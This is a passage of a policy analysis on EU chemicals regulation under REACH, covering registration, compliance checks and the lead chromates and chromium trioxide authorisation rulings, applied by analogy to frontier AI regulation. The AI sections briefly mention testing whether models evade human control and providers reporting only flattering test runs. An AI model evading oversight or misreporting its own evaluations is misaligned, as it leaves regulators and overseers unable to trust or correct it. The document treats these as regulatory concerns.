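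Tonnage is a rough proxy for exposure. A few tonnes of an ingredient in kitchen sprays may be inhaled by more people than thousands of tonnes inside sealed factory equipment. *Analysis of health concerns not addressed by REACH for low tonnage chemicals* examined over 20,000 registered substances and found that only 19% had data on every area of health concern. For 62%, the data covered only acute exposure, allergic sensitisation and genetic damage. Much of this gap is lawful, because a company in the lowest tonnage band can meet every requirement without filing any data on the effects of breathing in the substance for 20 years.

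Companies also don't have to run every test in the table. *Towards Non-Animal Testing in European Regulatory Toxicology* (Stoykova, 2025) stresses that REACH permits animal testing only as a last resort. A company may therefore argue that a test is unnecessary or fill the gap in another way. In *read-across*, for example, it uses results for a chemical with a similar structure. This saves animals and money, but somebody has to judge whether the two chemicals are similar enough.

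### Several companies, one set of data

Acetone has the same hazards whoever makes it, so it would be wasteful for each manufacturer to test it. A company that wants to register a substance first asks ECHA whether others have already done so, and joins them if they have. One company, the lead registrant, files the shared hazard data for the group, and each of the others files its own registration with its identity, tonnage and other details.

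REACH has far more registrations than substances because several companies often register the same substance. For the last big deadline, which covered existing chemicals at 1 to 100 tonnes, ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018) count 32,515 registrations for 10,708 substances, about three per substance. Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?* puts the total across all volumes at nearly 90,000 registrations after ten years.

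Companies that register a substance jointly must share the costs in a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way. The owner of an animal study can't use it to keep a competitor off the market. If negotiations fail, ECHA can let the competitor refer to the study, and the owner can then claim a share of its cost. A company may file some data separately if, for instance, it disagrees with the lead registrant's choice of studies.

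### The completeness check

ECHA has three weeks to check a new dossier, though it had longer around major past deadlines. Software checks for empty fields and missing documents, and staff also check some dossiers (31% in 2025). Article 20 of REACH expressly excludes any assessment of the quality or adequacy of the data from this check. If ECHA raises no objection within the three weeks, the company may start making or importing the substance.

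In 2025 ECHA received 13,978 dossiers, including updates, and asked companies for missing items 639 times. It issued 13,600 positive decisions and 151 negative ones, a refusal rate of about 1%. The negative decisions went to companies that hadn't completed their data or paid the fee, so the rate reflects paperwork problems.

A registration number means that a company has told ECHA about a chemical's hazards and how it proposes to control them, not that the chemical has been found safe. Benzene causes leukaemia, and companies have registered it in enormous quantities. *Use of new approach methodologies (NAMs) to meet regulatory requirements* describes REACH as not a pre-marketing approval process "in the strictest sense". That wording is, if anything, too cautious, because for an ordinary chemical no authority approves anything except the completeness of the file.

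### What ECHA and the member states examine afterwards

The quality of the data comes up only in *evaluation*, which has separate procedures for planned tests, for dossiers and for substances.

Before a company runs one of the long animal studies needed in the top two bands, it must send ECHA a *testing proposal*, and ECHA must examine every one. If the test uses vertebrate animals, ECHA first publishes the proposal for 45 days so that anybody who already has the data can come forward. It then accepts, changes or rejects the test. ECHA issued 70 draft decisions on testing proposals in 2025. The company needs ECHA's approval to run the experiment, but it can sell the chemical in the meantime.

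In a *compliance check*, ECHA selects a dossier and examines whether the data meet the legal requirements. For example, it may reject a read-across argument because the two chemicals break down differently in the body. It then either closes the case or drafts a decision ordering the company to supply the missing information by a deadline. ECHA can also ask for an audit of the laboratory behind a study. It did so 12 times in 2025, choosing 11 of the studies at random.

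*Substance evaluation* starts with a suspicion about a chemical, for instance that it disrupts hormones. A member state takes on the substance under a rolling three-year plan and has 12 months to propose requests for more information. These requests can go beyond the standard list for the tonnage band, so substance evaluation is the only one of these procedures that can deal with a danger the list doesn't cover. It is rare, with 12 final decisions in 2025. According to a summary of ECHA's latest five-year report by CIRS Group, a consultancy, member states needed more information in about half the cases in the five years to 2025.

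### When ECHA decides and when the Commission does

ECHA has more power here than EMA has over medicines, because its decisions on evaluation bind companies directly. They go through the following steps:

1. ECHA, or the evaluating member state, sends the company a draft decision, and the company has 30 days to comment.
2. The member states then have 30 days to propose amendments. If none does, ECHA adopts the decision.
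3. If a member state proposes an amendment, the draft goes to the Member State Committee, in which each government has one member. The committee has 60 days to agree.
4. If the committee is unanimous, ECHA adopts the decision as agreed. If even one member holds out, the Commission decides, together with a committee of national representatives.

Checking dossiers is suitable work for an agency. Whether a dossier lacks a 90-day study is a technical question with a legal answer, so the *Meroni* limits on delegation are easy to respect. Requiring unanimity also tests whether a question really is technical, since a dispute that scientists from all the member states can't settle may well involve a choice of policy.

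In the early 2010s, the member states disagreed about which study companies should use to look for harm to reproduction, an older one covering two generations of animals or a newer one that usually needs fewer animals. ECHA had to pass some 200 cases to the Commission, where they stayed until the Commission changed the data requirements in 2015. Requiring ECHA to refer these disputes kept a policy question away from the agency, but it also meant years without data on chemicals sold in large volumes.

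A company can challenge ECHA's decision before the agency's own Board of Appeal, and then in the General Court. An appeal to the Board suspends the decision. In September 2014, ECHA ordered further tests on triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient. The Board upheld most of the order in December 2016 and gave the manufacturer about two more years, so it had roughly four years in total to comply.

ECHA cannot fine a company that ignores a decision. It informs the national authorities, who are responsible for penalties. The Court of Justice held in 2021, in *Germany v Esso Raffinage*, that ECHA has to take a formal decision, with the member states involved, even to conclude that a company's reply doesn't meet the original request.

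### How many dossiers ECHA checks

REACH originally required ECHA to check at least 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band. The Commission raised the minimum to 20% after an action plan in 2019, and ECHA has met it. JD Supra reported that ECHA checked about 15,000 registrations between 2009 and 2023, or 21% of full registrations and around 30% of those at 100 tonnes or more. By the end of 2025, coverage in these higher bands had reached 34.5%, according to CIRS Group.

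These percentages count registrations, and one check often covers a whole group of companies. The 301 checks in 2023 covered more than 1,750 registrations but only 274 substances. The 21% therefore took less work than it might seem, but checking a group's registrations together is efficient because the companies share one set of hazard data.

### How many are deficient

In 2018 ECHA requested further information in 211 of 286 evaluations (74%), according to Assent's *Report Finds Majority of REACH Registrations Missing Data*. In the five years from 2021 it requested 6,693 pieces of information in 1,198 decisions. ECHA still found substantial non-compliance in many dossiers, according to CIRS Group's summary of its report on the period.

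ECHA deliberately looks for dossiers that may have gaps, so its figures probably overstate the problem in the average dossier. The German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) surveyed the database more broadly. *REACH Compliance* (Springer, Müller and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,814 dossiers for chemicals at 1,000 tonnes or more. A later report, also titled *REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Menz and colleagues, 2020), screened 2,053 dossiers for chemicals at 100 to 1,000 tonnes. It looked for standard studies on eight subjects, such as reproductive toxicity and build-up in organisms, and followed 500 of the dossiers through two closer checks of the companies' reasons for not testing.

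On average, 45% of the entries on a subject complied with REACH, 24% did not, and 31% were too complex to settle within the project. If the unresolved entries failed as often as the resolved ones, the total non-compliant share would be about 35%.

The German figure of 24% and ECHA's 74% can both be right because they measure different things. Assent treats the 24% as a share of dossiers, but Oertel and colleagues counted entries on single subjects. If each of eight entries had a 24% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that a dossier had at least one failure would be 1 − 0.76^8, or about 89%. In reality, failures cluster in careless dossiers, so the true share is lower. Even so, a moderate error rate for each entry is compatible with most dossiers having at least one failure.

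Some importers don't register their substances at all. An EU-wide enforcement project found that a third of the substances it checked in imported mixtures had no REACH registration, according to EU Chemicals Platform's *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products* (2026).

### How long it takes to get the missing data

ECHA has up to 12 months from the start of a compliance check to prepare a draft decision. If a member state proposes an amendment, the comment periods, the referral to the Member State Committee and the committee's deadline add about four and a half months. The company then needs time to find a laboratory, run the study and write it up. If ECHA allows two years, which is reasonable for a long reproduction study, the data arrive more than three years after the check began. ECHA must then examine them, and it admits in its five-year report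 that it has a backlog in this follow-up work.

The company may sell the chemical throughout. A firm that filed a weak dossier can therefore postpone paying for a study for years without penalty. With a conditionally approved medicine, by contrast, the CHMP has at least assessed the incomplete data before sales begin.

### Is there really no market without data?

The environmental law organisation ClientEarth argues in *No data, no market* (2023) that the principle of "no data, no market" is still a slogan. Of about 26,000 registered substances, it writes, "maybe 500" are truly studied, tracked and understood. Companies update only 10% of registrations each year, so much of the information is probably out of date. ClientEarth wants more data on substances below ten tonnes, registration of polymers, an update at least every two years, and a power for ECHA to commission its own market studies.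 It considers any system structurally weak if it depends on what companies choose to submit.

*No data, no market… really?*, a study of how REACH works in practice, finds that regulators and industry use the regulation to compromise systematically and to teach companies about chemical risks. The study calls this *co-management* and considers it necessary because companies have far more information and resources than the authorities, although it weakens the principle of "no data, no market".

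ECHA's reply is mostly about how it uses the data it has. In the announcement of its 2026 report, reproduced by Certifico (2026), the agency says it has moved from receiving registrations to systematically examining them, so that it can sooner identify substances that need regulation. It has screened all the high-tonnage dossiers. In 2025 it also screened 119 substances that companies had newly registered above 100 tonnes or moved up into that range, and found a potential need for official classification or restriction in 18. It reassessed the need for regulation for three groups of chemicals after companies supplied missing data, and confirmed that none needed further action. Three groups are too few to prove much, but they show that a missing study doesn't always mean an undetected danger.

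ECHA hardly disputes the gaps themselves. When the German results came out in October 2018, it published a response titled *Data on chemicals need to be improved* (listed by the Food Packaging Forum). The 2026 announcement lists data quality and late updates among the remaining problems.

The critics are right that REACH's slogan, "no data, no market", is inaccurate. "No dossier, no market" would be accurate, because a company needs a registration to sell but may sell with a poor one. But stricter enforcement would mean more animal testing, which ClientEarth's paper largely passes over. The Commission first estimated that REACH would require tests on 2.6 million animals. Stoykova reports that the number has already doubled and expects compliance checks to push it higher. Before REACH, moreover, the authorities knew little about existing chemicals and had to show that one might be dangerous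 before they could demand a test.

### What a frontier model's registration could contain

Published proposals for registering AI are few and fairly general. *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (Dodds, 2020) uses REACH as the starting point for a self-described thought experiment. Companies would register systems for certain well-defined uses, such as facial recognition, with standard documentation and tests under agreed protocols, and would share data and costs. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry for large AI models in the United States. Neither proposal is as detailed as REACH's annexes, which specify the studies required for each tonnage band.

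An equivalent for models might look like this, with each band again adding to the ones below:

| Training compute (FLOP) | What the provider would file |
|---|---|
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Who made the model, which model it builds on, how people will get access to it, and results on a short set of standard safety tests |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | Tests of whether it helps with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and a safety report on its main uses |
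| 10^25 to 10^26 | Outside experts' attempts to defeat its safeguards, experiments that compare novices with and without the model, and evidence that thieves could not easily take its weights |
| Above 10^26 | Long trials in which it works as an autonomous agent, tests of whether it evades human control, and an outside laboratory's repetition of the most important results |

Compute has a similar weakness to tonnage, because a developer can train a small model on a stronger model's answers and get much of its ability with a fraction of the computation. Compute also doesn't measure exposure, which tonnage at least approximates. A better rule would also band models by their number of users in the EU and assign each model the higher of its two bands.

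*Testing proposals* would transfer well to AI. ECHA approves long animal studies in advance because the test itself does harm. Tests of AI can also go wrong, as in the OpenAI incident of July 2026. Providers could submit plans for the riskiest tests, such as letting a model attempt cyberattacks, and an authority would check how each plan would contain the model.

*Joint submission* would be less useful, because two companies' models are not the same substance. But it would suit companies that adapt the same published model, since they could rely on the original developer's tests and file information only on what their changes affect. Providers would be tempted to use *read-across* for every minor update. An authority could accept it if the provider repeated a sample of the old tests on the new version and got the same results.

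The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2455* (2025) adds a safeguard against selective reporting to chemicals law. It sets up a common data platform with a database of study notifications, which records studies when companies commission them, so a company can't easily hide a study that gave an unwelcome result. AI companies would need such a rule even more, because they can run a test hundreds of times with slightly different instructions and report only the most flattering run.

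### How far the AI Act's notification falls short

Article 52 requires a notification for models above the 10^25 threshold, showing that the model meets the condition for the category. The notification establishes that a large model exists and who is responsible for it, roughly the information in the first line of a REACH dossier.

The notification doesn't have to include any test results. The Commission sees those only if it requests the technical documentation or the provider sends a Model Report under the voluntary code. The AI Act also has a single threshold, where REACH has four tonnage bands. It doesn't require a completeness check before launch or set a minimum share of models that the AI Office must examine. Article 5 of REACH bars a company from selling an unregistered chemical, but Article 52 of the AI Act doesn't bar a provider from launching a model it has failed to notify.

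After the filing, however, the AI Office is better equipped than ECHA. It can evaluate a model itself, whereas ECHA must order the company to run the tests, and the Commission can fine a provider directly. It also has far fewer products to review. Models above 10^25 FLOP probably number in the dozens or low hundreds, while ECHA concluded 190 compliance checks in 2025 alone. With comparable staff, the Office could read every dossier in the upper bands instead of sampling one in five.

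Legislators who wanted to turn the notification into a registration could start by making the Model Report compulsory and forbidding a launch until the Office had confirmed that the report was complete. To avoid ECHA's long wait for missing data, they could also make a registration lapse if the provider missed the deadline for supplying them. This would give providers of hosted models a strong incentive to comply. But a lapse would come too late for published weights, so the Office would need to judge the quality of those dossiers before release, which would turn registration into authorisation.

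## Authorising the most dangerous chemicals, and the lead chromates judgment

REACH also has an authorisation procedure, for a short list of its most dangerous chemicals. After a set date, nobody may use a listed chemical unless the Commission has authorised that use. The burden of proof is on the company, which for many of these chemicals must prove that nothing safer would do the same job. This is stricter on paper than the test for medicines, because the CHMP can recommend a drug whose benefits outweigh its risks even if a better drug exists. But the Commission granted nearly every application until 2019, when Sweden won a lawsuit over two paint pigments.

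### From the candidate list to a decision

A *substance of very high concern* is typically a chemical that causes cancer or genetic mutations, harms reproduction, or is toxic, breaks down very slowly and builds up in living things. Others, such as chemicals that disrupt hormones, can qualify if they give equivalent cause for concern. An authorisation comes at the end of six steps:

1. A member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, proposes to identify a substance as being of very high concern. If the proposal attracts comments, ECHA's Member State Committee has to agree unanimously, or else the Commission decides.
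2. ECHA puts the substance on the *candidate list*. Companies may go on using it, but a supplier must tell business customers if an article contains more than 0.1% of it, and must tell consumers who ask.
3. ECHA recommends some of the candidates for Annex XIV, the list of substances that need authorisation. The Commission decides together with the member states, and sets a *sunset date* after which unauthorised use is illegal.
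4. A company that wants to continue applies for each use. If it applies at least 18 months before the sunset date, it may carry on until the Commission decides, however long that takes.
5. ECHA asks the public about alternatives. Its Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) then examines the risks, and its Committee for Socio-economic Analysis (SEAC) examines the benefits and the alternatives. They have ten months to draft their opinions.
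6. The Commission has three months to draft a decision, on which the member states vote in the REACH Committee. Every authorisation has a review date, and it expires then unless the holder has asked for a review in time.

Few substances on the candidate list reach Annex XIV. In the five years to 2025, ECHA added 44 substances to the list, bringing the total to 253, but recommended only 19 for authorisation, according to CIRS Group.

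### The two grounds in Article 60

The Commission must authorise a use if the company shows that the risk "is adequately controlled". For human health, this usually means that exposure stays below the *derived no-effect level*, the highest exposure that toxicologists consider harmless. Suppose the level for a solvent is 10 milligrams per cubic metre of air, and the air in a company's factory never contains more than 2. The company gets its authorisation even if a safer solvent exists, but must then submit a plan for switching to it.

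This ground isn't available for the many carcinogens with no known safe level, or for chemicals that persist and build up in living things. The second ground, in Article 60(4), has two conditions. The socio-economic benefits of the use must outweigh the risk to health or the environment, and there must be no suitable alternative substance or technology, so even a very profitable use of a carcinogen fails if a safer product would do.

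### Two pigments and one applicant

Lead sulfochromate yellow and lead chromate molybdate sulfate red are bright, durable pigments that manufacturers have used on cranes, steel bridges and road markings. They can cause cancer and harm reproduction. The Commission put them in Annex XIV in February 2012, with a sunset date of 21 May 2015.

DCC Maastricht, the European representative of a Canadian pigment maker, was the only company to apply. On 19 November 2013, two days before the deadline, it applied to sell both pigments for six uses: mixing them into paint, mixing them into plastics, industrial painting of metal, industrial colouring of plastics, professional painting of metal or roads, and hot-melt road marking.

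ECHA's committees adopted their opinions in December 2014. RAC could not determine a safe level of exposure, so DCC had to rely on Article 60(4). RAC thought the company's safety measures would limit the risk, provided that workers used the protective equipment as described. SEAC concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks and that DCC's customers had no suitable alternative. It recommended review periods of twelve years for four of the uses and seven for the other two.

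But other paint producers and their customers had described alternatives in the public consultation. In the REACH Committee, two member states and Norway reported that nobody used the pigments in yellow road paint on their territory, and one of the two member states had banned that use 20 years earlier. The committee nevertheless approved the Commission's draft by 23 votes to three, with two abstentions, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Sweden* (2021).

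The Commission authorised all six uses on 7 September 2016, 20 months after it had received the opinions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 7.9.2016 granting an authorisation* (2016) refers repeatedly to "difficulties in fully ascertaining the lack of technically feasible alternatives". Because of these difficulties, the Commission shortened the review periods to seven and four years, counted from the sunset date, and attached unusual conditions:

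- Customers could use the pigments only where they needed a performance that no other substance could provide.
- They had to explain to ECHA by 30 June 2017 why they needed the pigments.
- DCC had to report to the Commission on alternatives by the end of 2017 and describe the authorised uses more precisely.

The Commission also capped annual sales at 2,100 tonnes for the yellow pigment and 900 tonnes for the red. The caps and the rules on protective equipment were ordinary safeguards, but the three conditions above required evidence that the Commission should have had before granting the authorisation.

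### Sweden's argument and the annulment

Sweden sued in November 2016, with support from Denmark, Finland and the European Parliament. It argued that the Commission had known that several member states had almost entirely phased out lead chromates, and that "plenty of alternatives" were available (EVISA, 2019). Sérafin's case note, *Une interprétation stricte des conditions nécessaires à l'octroi d'une autorisation*, divides the main plea into three complaints: that the Commission had made no assessment of its own, that it had authorised the uses without establishing that no alternatives were available, and that it had tried to make up for a weak analysis with conditions and short review periods.

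The General Court annulled the authorisation on 7 March 2019 in case T-837/16. It upheld the second complaint, so it did not need to decide the others, though its reasoning also deals with the third.

The court held that the applicant, not ECHA or the Commission, bears the burden of proof and must show that no suitable alternative exists. However, the Commission must help to establish the facts and can't rely only on what the parties submit. If it adopts a committee's opinion, it must check that the reasoning is complete, consistent and relevant. When other companies or governments contradict the applicant, it must examine the evidence more closely. In this case, the Commission had mostly asked DCC more questions, and the answers did not clarify which uses lacked an alternative.

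If doubt about alternatives remains at the end, the applicant has not met its burden of proof and the Commission must refuse. The General Court made an exception for negligible doubt, if the Commission has examined the matter in detail and has enough reliable information. It also held that the Commission can't use conditions to leave open whether the applicant qualifies. Conditions can't make up for missing proof, though they may make an authorised use safer.

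### Alternatives available in general

The judgment also changed the test for alternatives. Before 2019, the Commission considered only whether an alternative was feasible for the applicant. This favours applicants, because a company that makes lead pigments will rarely find it profitable to stop. The General Court added a first question, which is whether suitable alternatives are available in the EU in general.

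According to the European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020), a suitable alternative must be safer than the listed substance, and technically and economically feasible in the EU. Companies must also be able to obtain it in practice, given production capacity and legal requirements. A substance that works only in a laboratory doesn't qualify. An applicant that can't use an existing suitable alternative must submit a *substitution plan*, a commitment to replace the dangerous substance on a timetable.

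| What the evidence shows | Result, if the benefits outweigh the risk |
|---|---|
| No suitable alternative is available in the EU | The Commission may authorise the use |
| One is available, but it isn't feasible for the applicant or its customers | The Commission may authorise the use if there is a substitution plan |
| One is available and feasible for them | The Commission must refuse |
| More than negligible doubt remains | The Commission must refuse |

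This seems a fair compromise. A small firm with old equipment gets time to change, but it can't use its own difficulties as proof that no alternative exists.

### The appeal

The Commission appealed in case C-389/19 P. It accepted that the applicant bears the burden of proof but argued that the General Court had set an impossible standard, since any scientific assessment contains some uncertainty. On 25 February 2021, the Court of Justice rejected this reading, finding that the General Court had not demanded absolute certainty and had expressly allowed for negligible doubt.

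In its second defence, the Commission conceded that alternatives were on the market for the intended uses, but said that they didn't perform as well and that it had chosen to accept no loss of performance. The Court answered that a decision on that basis would be unlawful. REACH exists partly to replace dangerous substances, and replacements would rarely succeed if they had to match the original in every respect, even for uses such as painting cranes, where a yellow that fades a little sooner may be good enough.

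The Commission also argued that it had granted only a partial authorisation, limited to cases where nothing else would work. The Court of Justice of the European Union found that this limit was no real restriction, because it repeated a requirement for any authorisation under Article 60(4). The limit left each customer to decide whether the requirement was met.

The Court did overturn one part of the 2019 judgment, the General Court's decision to annul the authorisation with immediate effect. The General Court had done this to protect human health, but the annulment left DCC free to sell the pigments without the authorisation's tonnage caps and review dates. Because DCC had applied before the deadline, its application was pending again, and it could keep selling until the Commission decided. Everyone involved had assumed that the annulment would stop sales, and ClientEarth's *EU tribunal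 deems lead chromates authorisation illegal* announced that DCC could no longer sell the pigments in the EU.

The Court of Justice kept the effects of the unlawful authorisation in force until the Commission adopted a new decision, because a defective authorisation with limits was safer than having no authorisation. The Commission admitted that it had misunderstood this point in the General Court proceedings.

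The Commission refused the application on 17 March 2022. By then two of the six uses, professional painting and hot-melt road marking, had lapsed because DCC had not asked for a review. For the other four, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 17.3.2022 refusing an authorisation* (2022) disagrees with SEAC and finds that DCC had not proved a lack of suitable alternatives. It relies on rival producers' submissions to the original consultation and on the experience of countries that had switched decades earlier. So most of the evidence that justified the refusal was available before the Commission granted the authorisation in 2016.

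Sweden won on nearly every point of law, but DCC had been able to sell the pigments for almost seven years after the sunset date. The authorisation for the last four uses was due to expire only two months after the refusal.

### Chromium trioxide

The next case, over chromium trioxide, had much larger consequences. Companies use this carcinogen for chrome plating and protecting aircraft parts from corrosion. In December 2020 the Commission granted a group of suppliers an authorisation that also covered their customers' uses in many industries. The European Parliament sued, and on 20 April 2023, in case C-144/21, the Court of Justice annulled most of it. The court did so because the risk assessment was inadequate and the information about alternatives was deficient, according to the University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2023.94* (2023).

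The European Commission's *European Court of Justice judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025), a set of answers for companies, explains what applicants must now do. They must describe a use precisely enough to compare it with alternatives, so "various items" is too vague. They must justify the function and the level of performance they need. A company that claims its customers would reject a substitute needs solid evidence that it tried to persuade them. The exposure data must represent every site the application covers, and for sites without measurements the applicant must show that conditions are similar enough to those at the measured sites.

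These demands extend the approach of the lead chromates judgment from alternatives to risk. They are also hard for a supplier with hundreds of different customers to meet. The Commission found 12 other pending applications non-compliant and asked for more information about them.

This time the Court had kept the effects of the annulled authorisation in force for one year, until 20 April 2024. The Commission missed that date and still had no new decision in May 2025. The rule for pending applications therefore applied to the companies, so they could continue to use chromium trioxide without having to meet the conditions attached to the authorisation. The Court's one-year limit had not prevented the problem that came up in the lead chromates case.

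Newer authorisations are much narrower. In April 2026 the Commission allowed a French company to use chromium trioxide to etch small plastic items for the cosmetics sector before plating them, with a review date of 1 July 2030 (European Commission, 2026). An authority can check whether alternatives exist for a use that narrow, but authorising each use separately means making many more decisions.

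### Refusals and delays

Refusals remain rare. The Commission first refused an authorisation in February 2019, according to Keller and Heckman's *Key REACH authorization judgments offer lessons*. In March, EEB's *Court of Justice*, a statement from a network of environmental groups, counted 185 authorisations and still put the Commission's approval rate at 100%. When the Commission later had to show that it was willing to refuse, it listed seven cases where it had proposed refusal. In two, the applicants withdrew before a decision.

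That list appears in the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances*, which closed an inquiry in June 2025. The Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, found that the Commission took an average of 14.5 months to draft a decision, although the law allows three. Discussions in the REACH Committee then added months or years. Meanwhile, companies that had applied on time could use the substances without the conditions an authorisation would impose. The Ombudsman could not rule out that some submitted incomplete applications for this purpose.

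The Commission blamed the number of applications, disagreements among the member states and the work of applying the new case law. It also said that it can't easily dismiss weak applications, because ECHA's committees have given favourable opinions on almost all of them and the applicants might sue. The Ombudsman replied that these opinions don't bind the Commission, and maintained the finding of maladministration.

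The Commission has a point about the workload. According to CIRS Group, ECHA received about 230 applications in the five years to 2025, nearly 90% of them for chromium(VI) compounds such as chromium trioxide. Many came from individual users who no longer trusted their suppliers' broad applications after the Court's ruling. But the case law can hardly explain why the first lead chromates decision took 20 months. The committees have also been slow to adapt. ClientEarth's *Lead Chromate case and SEAC* (2021) complained, more than two years after the first judgment, that SEAC still didn't systematically identify uncertainties.

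### From authorisation to restriction

The Commission told the Ombudsman that it now hesitates to add substances to Annex XIV and increasingly prefers *restriction*. A restriction is a general rule that bans or limits a substance, for everybody or for certain uses, without individual applications. ECHA or a member state prepares the proposal, RAC and SEAC give opinions, and the Commission decides with the member states. The EU adopted 11 restrictions between 2022 and July 2026, and six more were in the final stages at that point, according to EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026).

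Chromium is the most important test of this change. ECHA proposed a restriction on chromium(VI) compounds in April 2025, and SEAC's draft opinion, which covers 13 of them, was open for consultation until 17 August 2026. The Chemical Industries Association says the restriction could replace the authorisation requirement. One rule with exposure limits would then apply instead of hundreds of individual decisions.

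Restriction also covers some products that authorisation misses. A European crane manufacturer can paint its cranes with a listed pigment only if that use is authorised, but a foreign company can ship cranes with the same paint into the EU. A restriction can cover both. However, it reverses the burden of proof, because the authorities must show that a risk is unacceptable before they can act. The Ombudsman objected that the Commission shouldn't avoid Annex XIV for administrative convenience. Still, a restriction that applies to everyone may protect people better than a strict burden of proof that takes seven years to have any effect.

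A reform of REACH was supposed to simplify both procedures. The Commission announced it in 2020 and postponed it several times, and its internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a draft in September 2025. On 27 April 2026, Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose the reform, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* reports that industry groups welcomed this.

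According to the Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), the Commission will instead amend the annexes of REACH through committees of national representatives, without a new law, and strengthen enforcement against imports. Amending the annexes can't change Article 60, which is in the main text of the regulation, so the two grounds for authorisation and the courts' interpretation of them still apply.

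### Burden of proof and doubt for a frontier model

Under the AI Act, the job of building a case against a model already on sale falls mostly to the Commission. A law modelled on Article 60 would instead require the provider to prove its case before launch.

The first ground, adequate control, could work for some models. A model has no safe dose, but a developer could show that it lacks a dangerous ability, for example with an experiment in which it helps novices no more than a search engine does. This would be similar to showing that exposure to a chemical is below the no-effect level. More capable models would fail that test, and their developers would have to rely on safeguards or turn to the second ground.

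The rule on doubt would need more adaptation. In the lead chromates case, the doubt was about a fact that the Commission could have settled by talking to paint makers. The main doubts about a frontier model are about rare events and attackers' ingenuity, and testing cannot remove them. If every such doubt barred approval, no frontier model could be approved.

Legislators would therefore have to define negligible doubt. They might require the developer to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 1,000 serious attempts to defeat the safeguards succeed. About 3,000 independent attempts without a success would be enough, by the same 3/*n* rule as for rare side effects. The developer and the authority could still argue about whether the attempts were varied enough, but that is easier than arguing about doubt in general.

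The chromium trioxide ruling would be useful here because it requires exposure data to represent every site. The equivalent for AI would be to require tests that represent how people will really use the model. Results from an English-language chatbot are weak evidence of how the same model behaves when it works in Polish, has access to a company's files and can run programs. The developer would have to test those settings too or explain why the difference doesn't matter.

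A regulator under such a law could not approve a model first and ask for the missing safety evidence later, as the Commission did with DCC. Medicines law permits this in a conditional marketing authorisation, but only because legislators wrote a separate route with its own criteria. Legislators who wanted the same flexibility for AI would have to write it into the law, or a court could annul approvals granted this way.

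The pigment case also shows that the burden of proof matters less than the rules in force while the authority is deciding. DCC bore the burden throughout and still kept selling. For a new model, the law could forbid a launch before approval, as it does for medicines. The difficult cases would be models already on the market when the law took effect. A provider should lose the right to keep such a model on the market if its application is seriously incomplete, and basic safeguards should bind it from the day it submits the application. Those safeguards should remain if a court annuls the decision.

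### An alternatives test for a model with no fixed use

The alternatives test assumes that the applicant can name a use. The Commission now rejects "various items" as a description of plated metal parts, and a general-purpose model has a much wider range of uses. The same model may translate a contract and debug a payroll system. Its developer can't list all its uses, let alone compare each with an alternative.

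An authority could instead apply the test to products built on the model, but this would do little for safety. A bank that wants to sort customers' emails could probably use a small model with no dangerous abilities, which would count against using a frontier model. Refusing to allow lead pigment in bridge paint removes the danger to the people who make, spray and remove that paint. But a model that the authority has approved only for tutoring can still help a pupil write malware. Its worst risks come from its abilities, and they remain as long as people can get access to it for any purpose.

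If whole models are compared and an older one counts as the safer alternative, the authority also has to say how much performance users should give up. Under the Court of Justice's reasoning, it couldn't answer "none", because every record-breaking model would then pass automatically. It also couldn't demand a large sacrifice without stopping progress, since better performance is the reason for building a new model. The Commission's 2022 decision offers a middle way, which is to test whether the applicant or its customers could cope with the loss by making a reasonable additional effort. Last year's model and an extra hour of human review might be enough for some programming work, but might not be for finding a new drug.

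A rival's model could also count as an alternative. That would reward the developer with the best safeguards. Rivals would know about safer products and have a motive to tell the authority about them, as the paint makers did, but they would also have a motive to exaggerate. The authority would need common safety tests before it could rank two companies' models, and a strict ranking might leave one company with the whole market.

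The test makes most sense for decisions about how to release a model. The authority would ask whether the developer could provide nearly the same benefit in a safer form, for example by keeping the weights on its own servers or by giving only vetted laboratories access to detailed help with virology. To choose the riskier form, the developer would have to show which users need it and why, and slightly greater convenience would not be enough.

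Some would have good reasons, such as researchers who need the weights for their work. Under REACH, the Commission could accept that an applicant had no feasible safer alternative yet and give it time to switch under a substitution plan. The same approach would work for a hosted model, because the provider can tighten access later, but not for published weights, which nobody can recall.

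## ENISA and cybersecurity certification

EASA, EMA and ECHA examine individual products, or the files that companies submit about them. ENISA instead drafts certification schemes, which set out how to test a type of digital product. Other bodies do the testing and issue the certificates. A company needs a certificate only if another EU or national law requires one.

### How a scheme is made

The basis for this work is Regulation 2019/881, the Cybersecurity Act. Its consolidated text on EUR-Lex sets out four steps:

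1. The Commission publishes a work programme of products that might benefit from a scheme, and asks ENISA to draft one.
2. ENISA sets up a working group for the scheme, with experts from national administrations, EU institutions and companies, and consults everyone else with an interest.
3. The European Cybersecurity Certification Group, in which the national certification authorities sit, gives an opinion on the draft. ENISA must take "utmost account" of it but may depart from it, or go ahead without one.
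4. The Commission may then adopt the scheme as an implementing act, after a vote by member state representatives.

The group of national authorities can also request a scheme. ENISA may refuse the group's request if it gives reasons, but it can't refuse the Commission's. Once a scheme is in force, the national schemes it covers lapse and member states may not create new ones. A company that wants that kind of certificate has to use the EU scheme.

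The *Meroni* limits on delegation cause little difficulty here, because the Commission adopts the rules and ENISA takes no decision that binds a company.

### Three assurance levels

A scheme can offer up to three *assurance levels*, depending on the risk of the product's intended use.

| Level | What the product should withstand | Minimum examination | Who vouches for the product |
|---|---|---|---|
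| Basic | Known basic risks | A review of the technical documents | An accredited body, or the maker if the scheme allows it |
| Substantial | Attackers with limited skills and resources | A check for publicly known vulnerabilities, and tests of the security functions | An accredited body |
| High | State-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources | The same, plus penetration testing, in which experts try to break in | The national certification authority, or a body acting with its approval |

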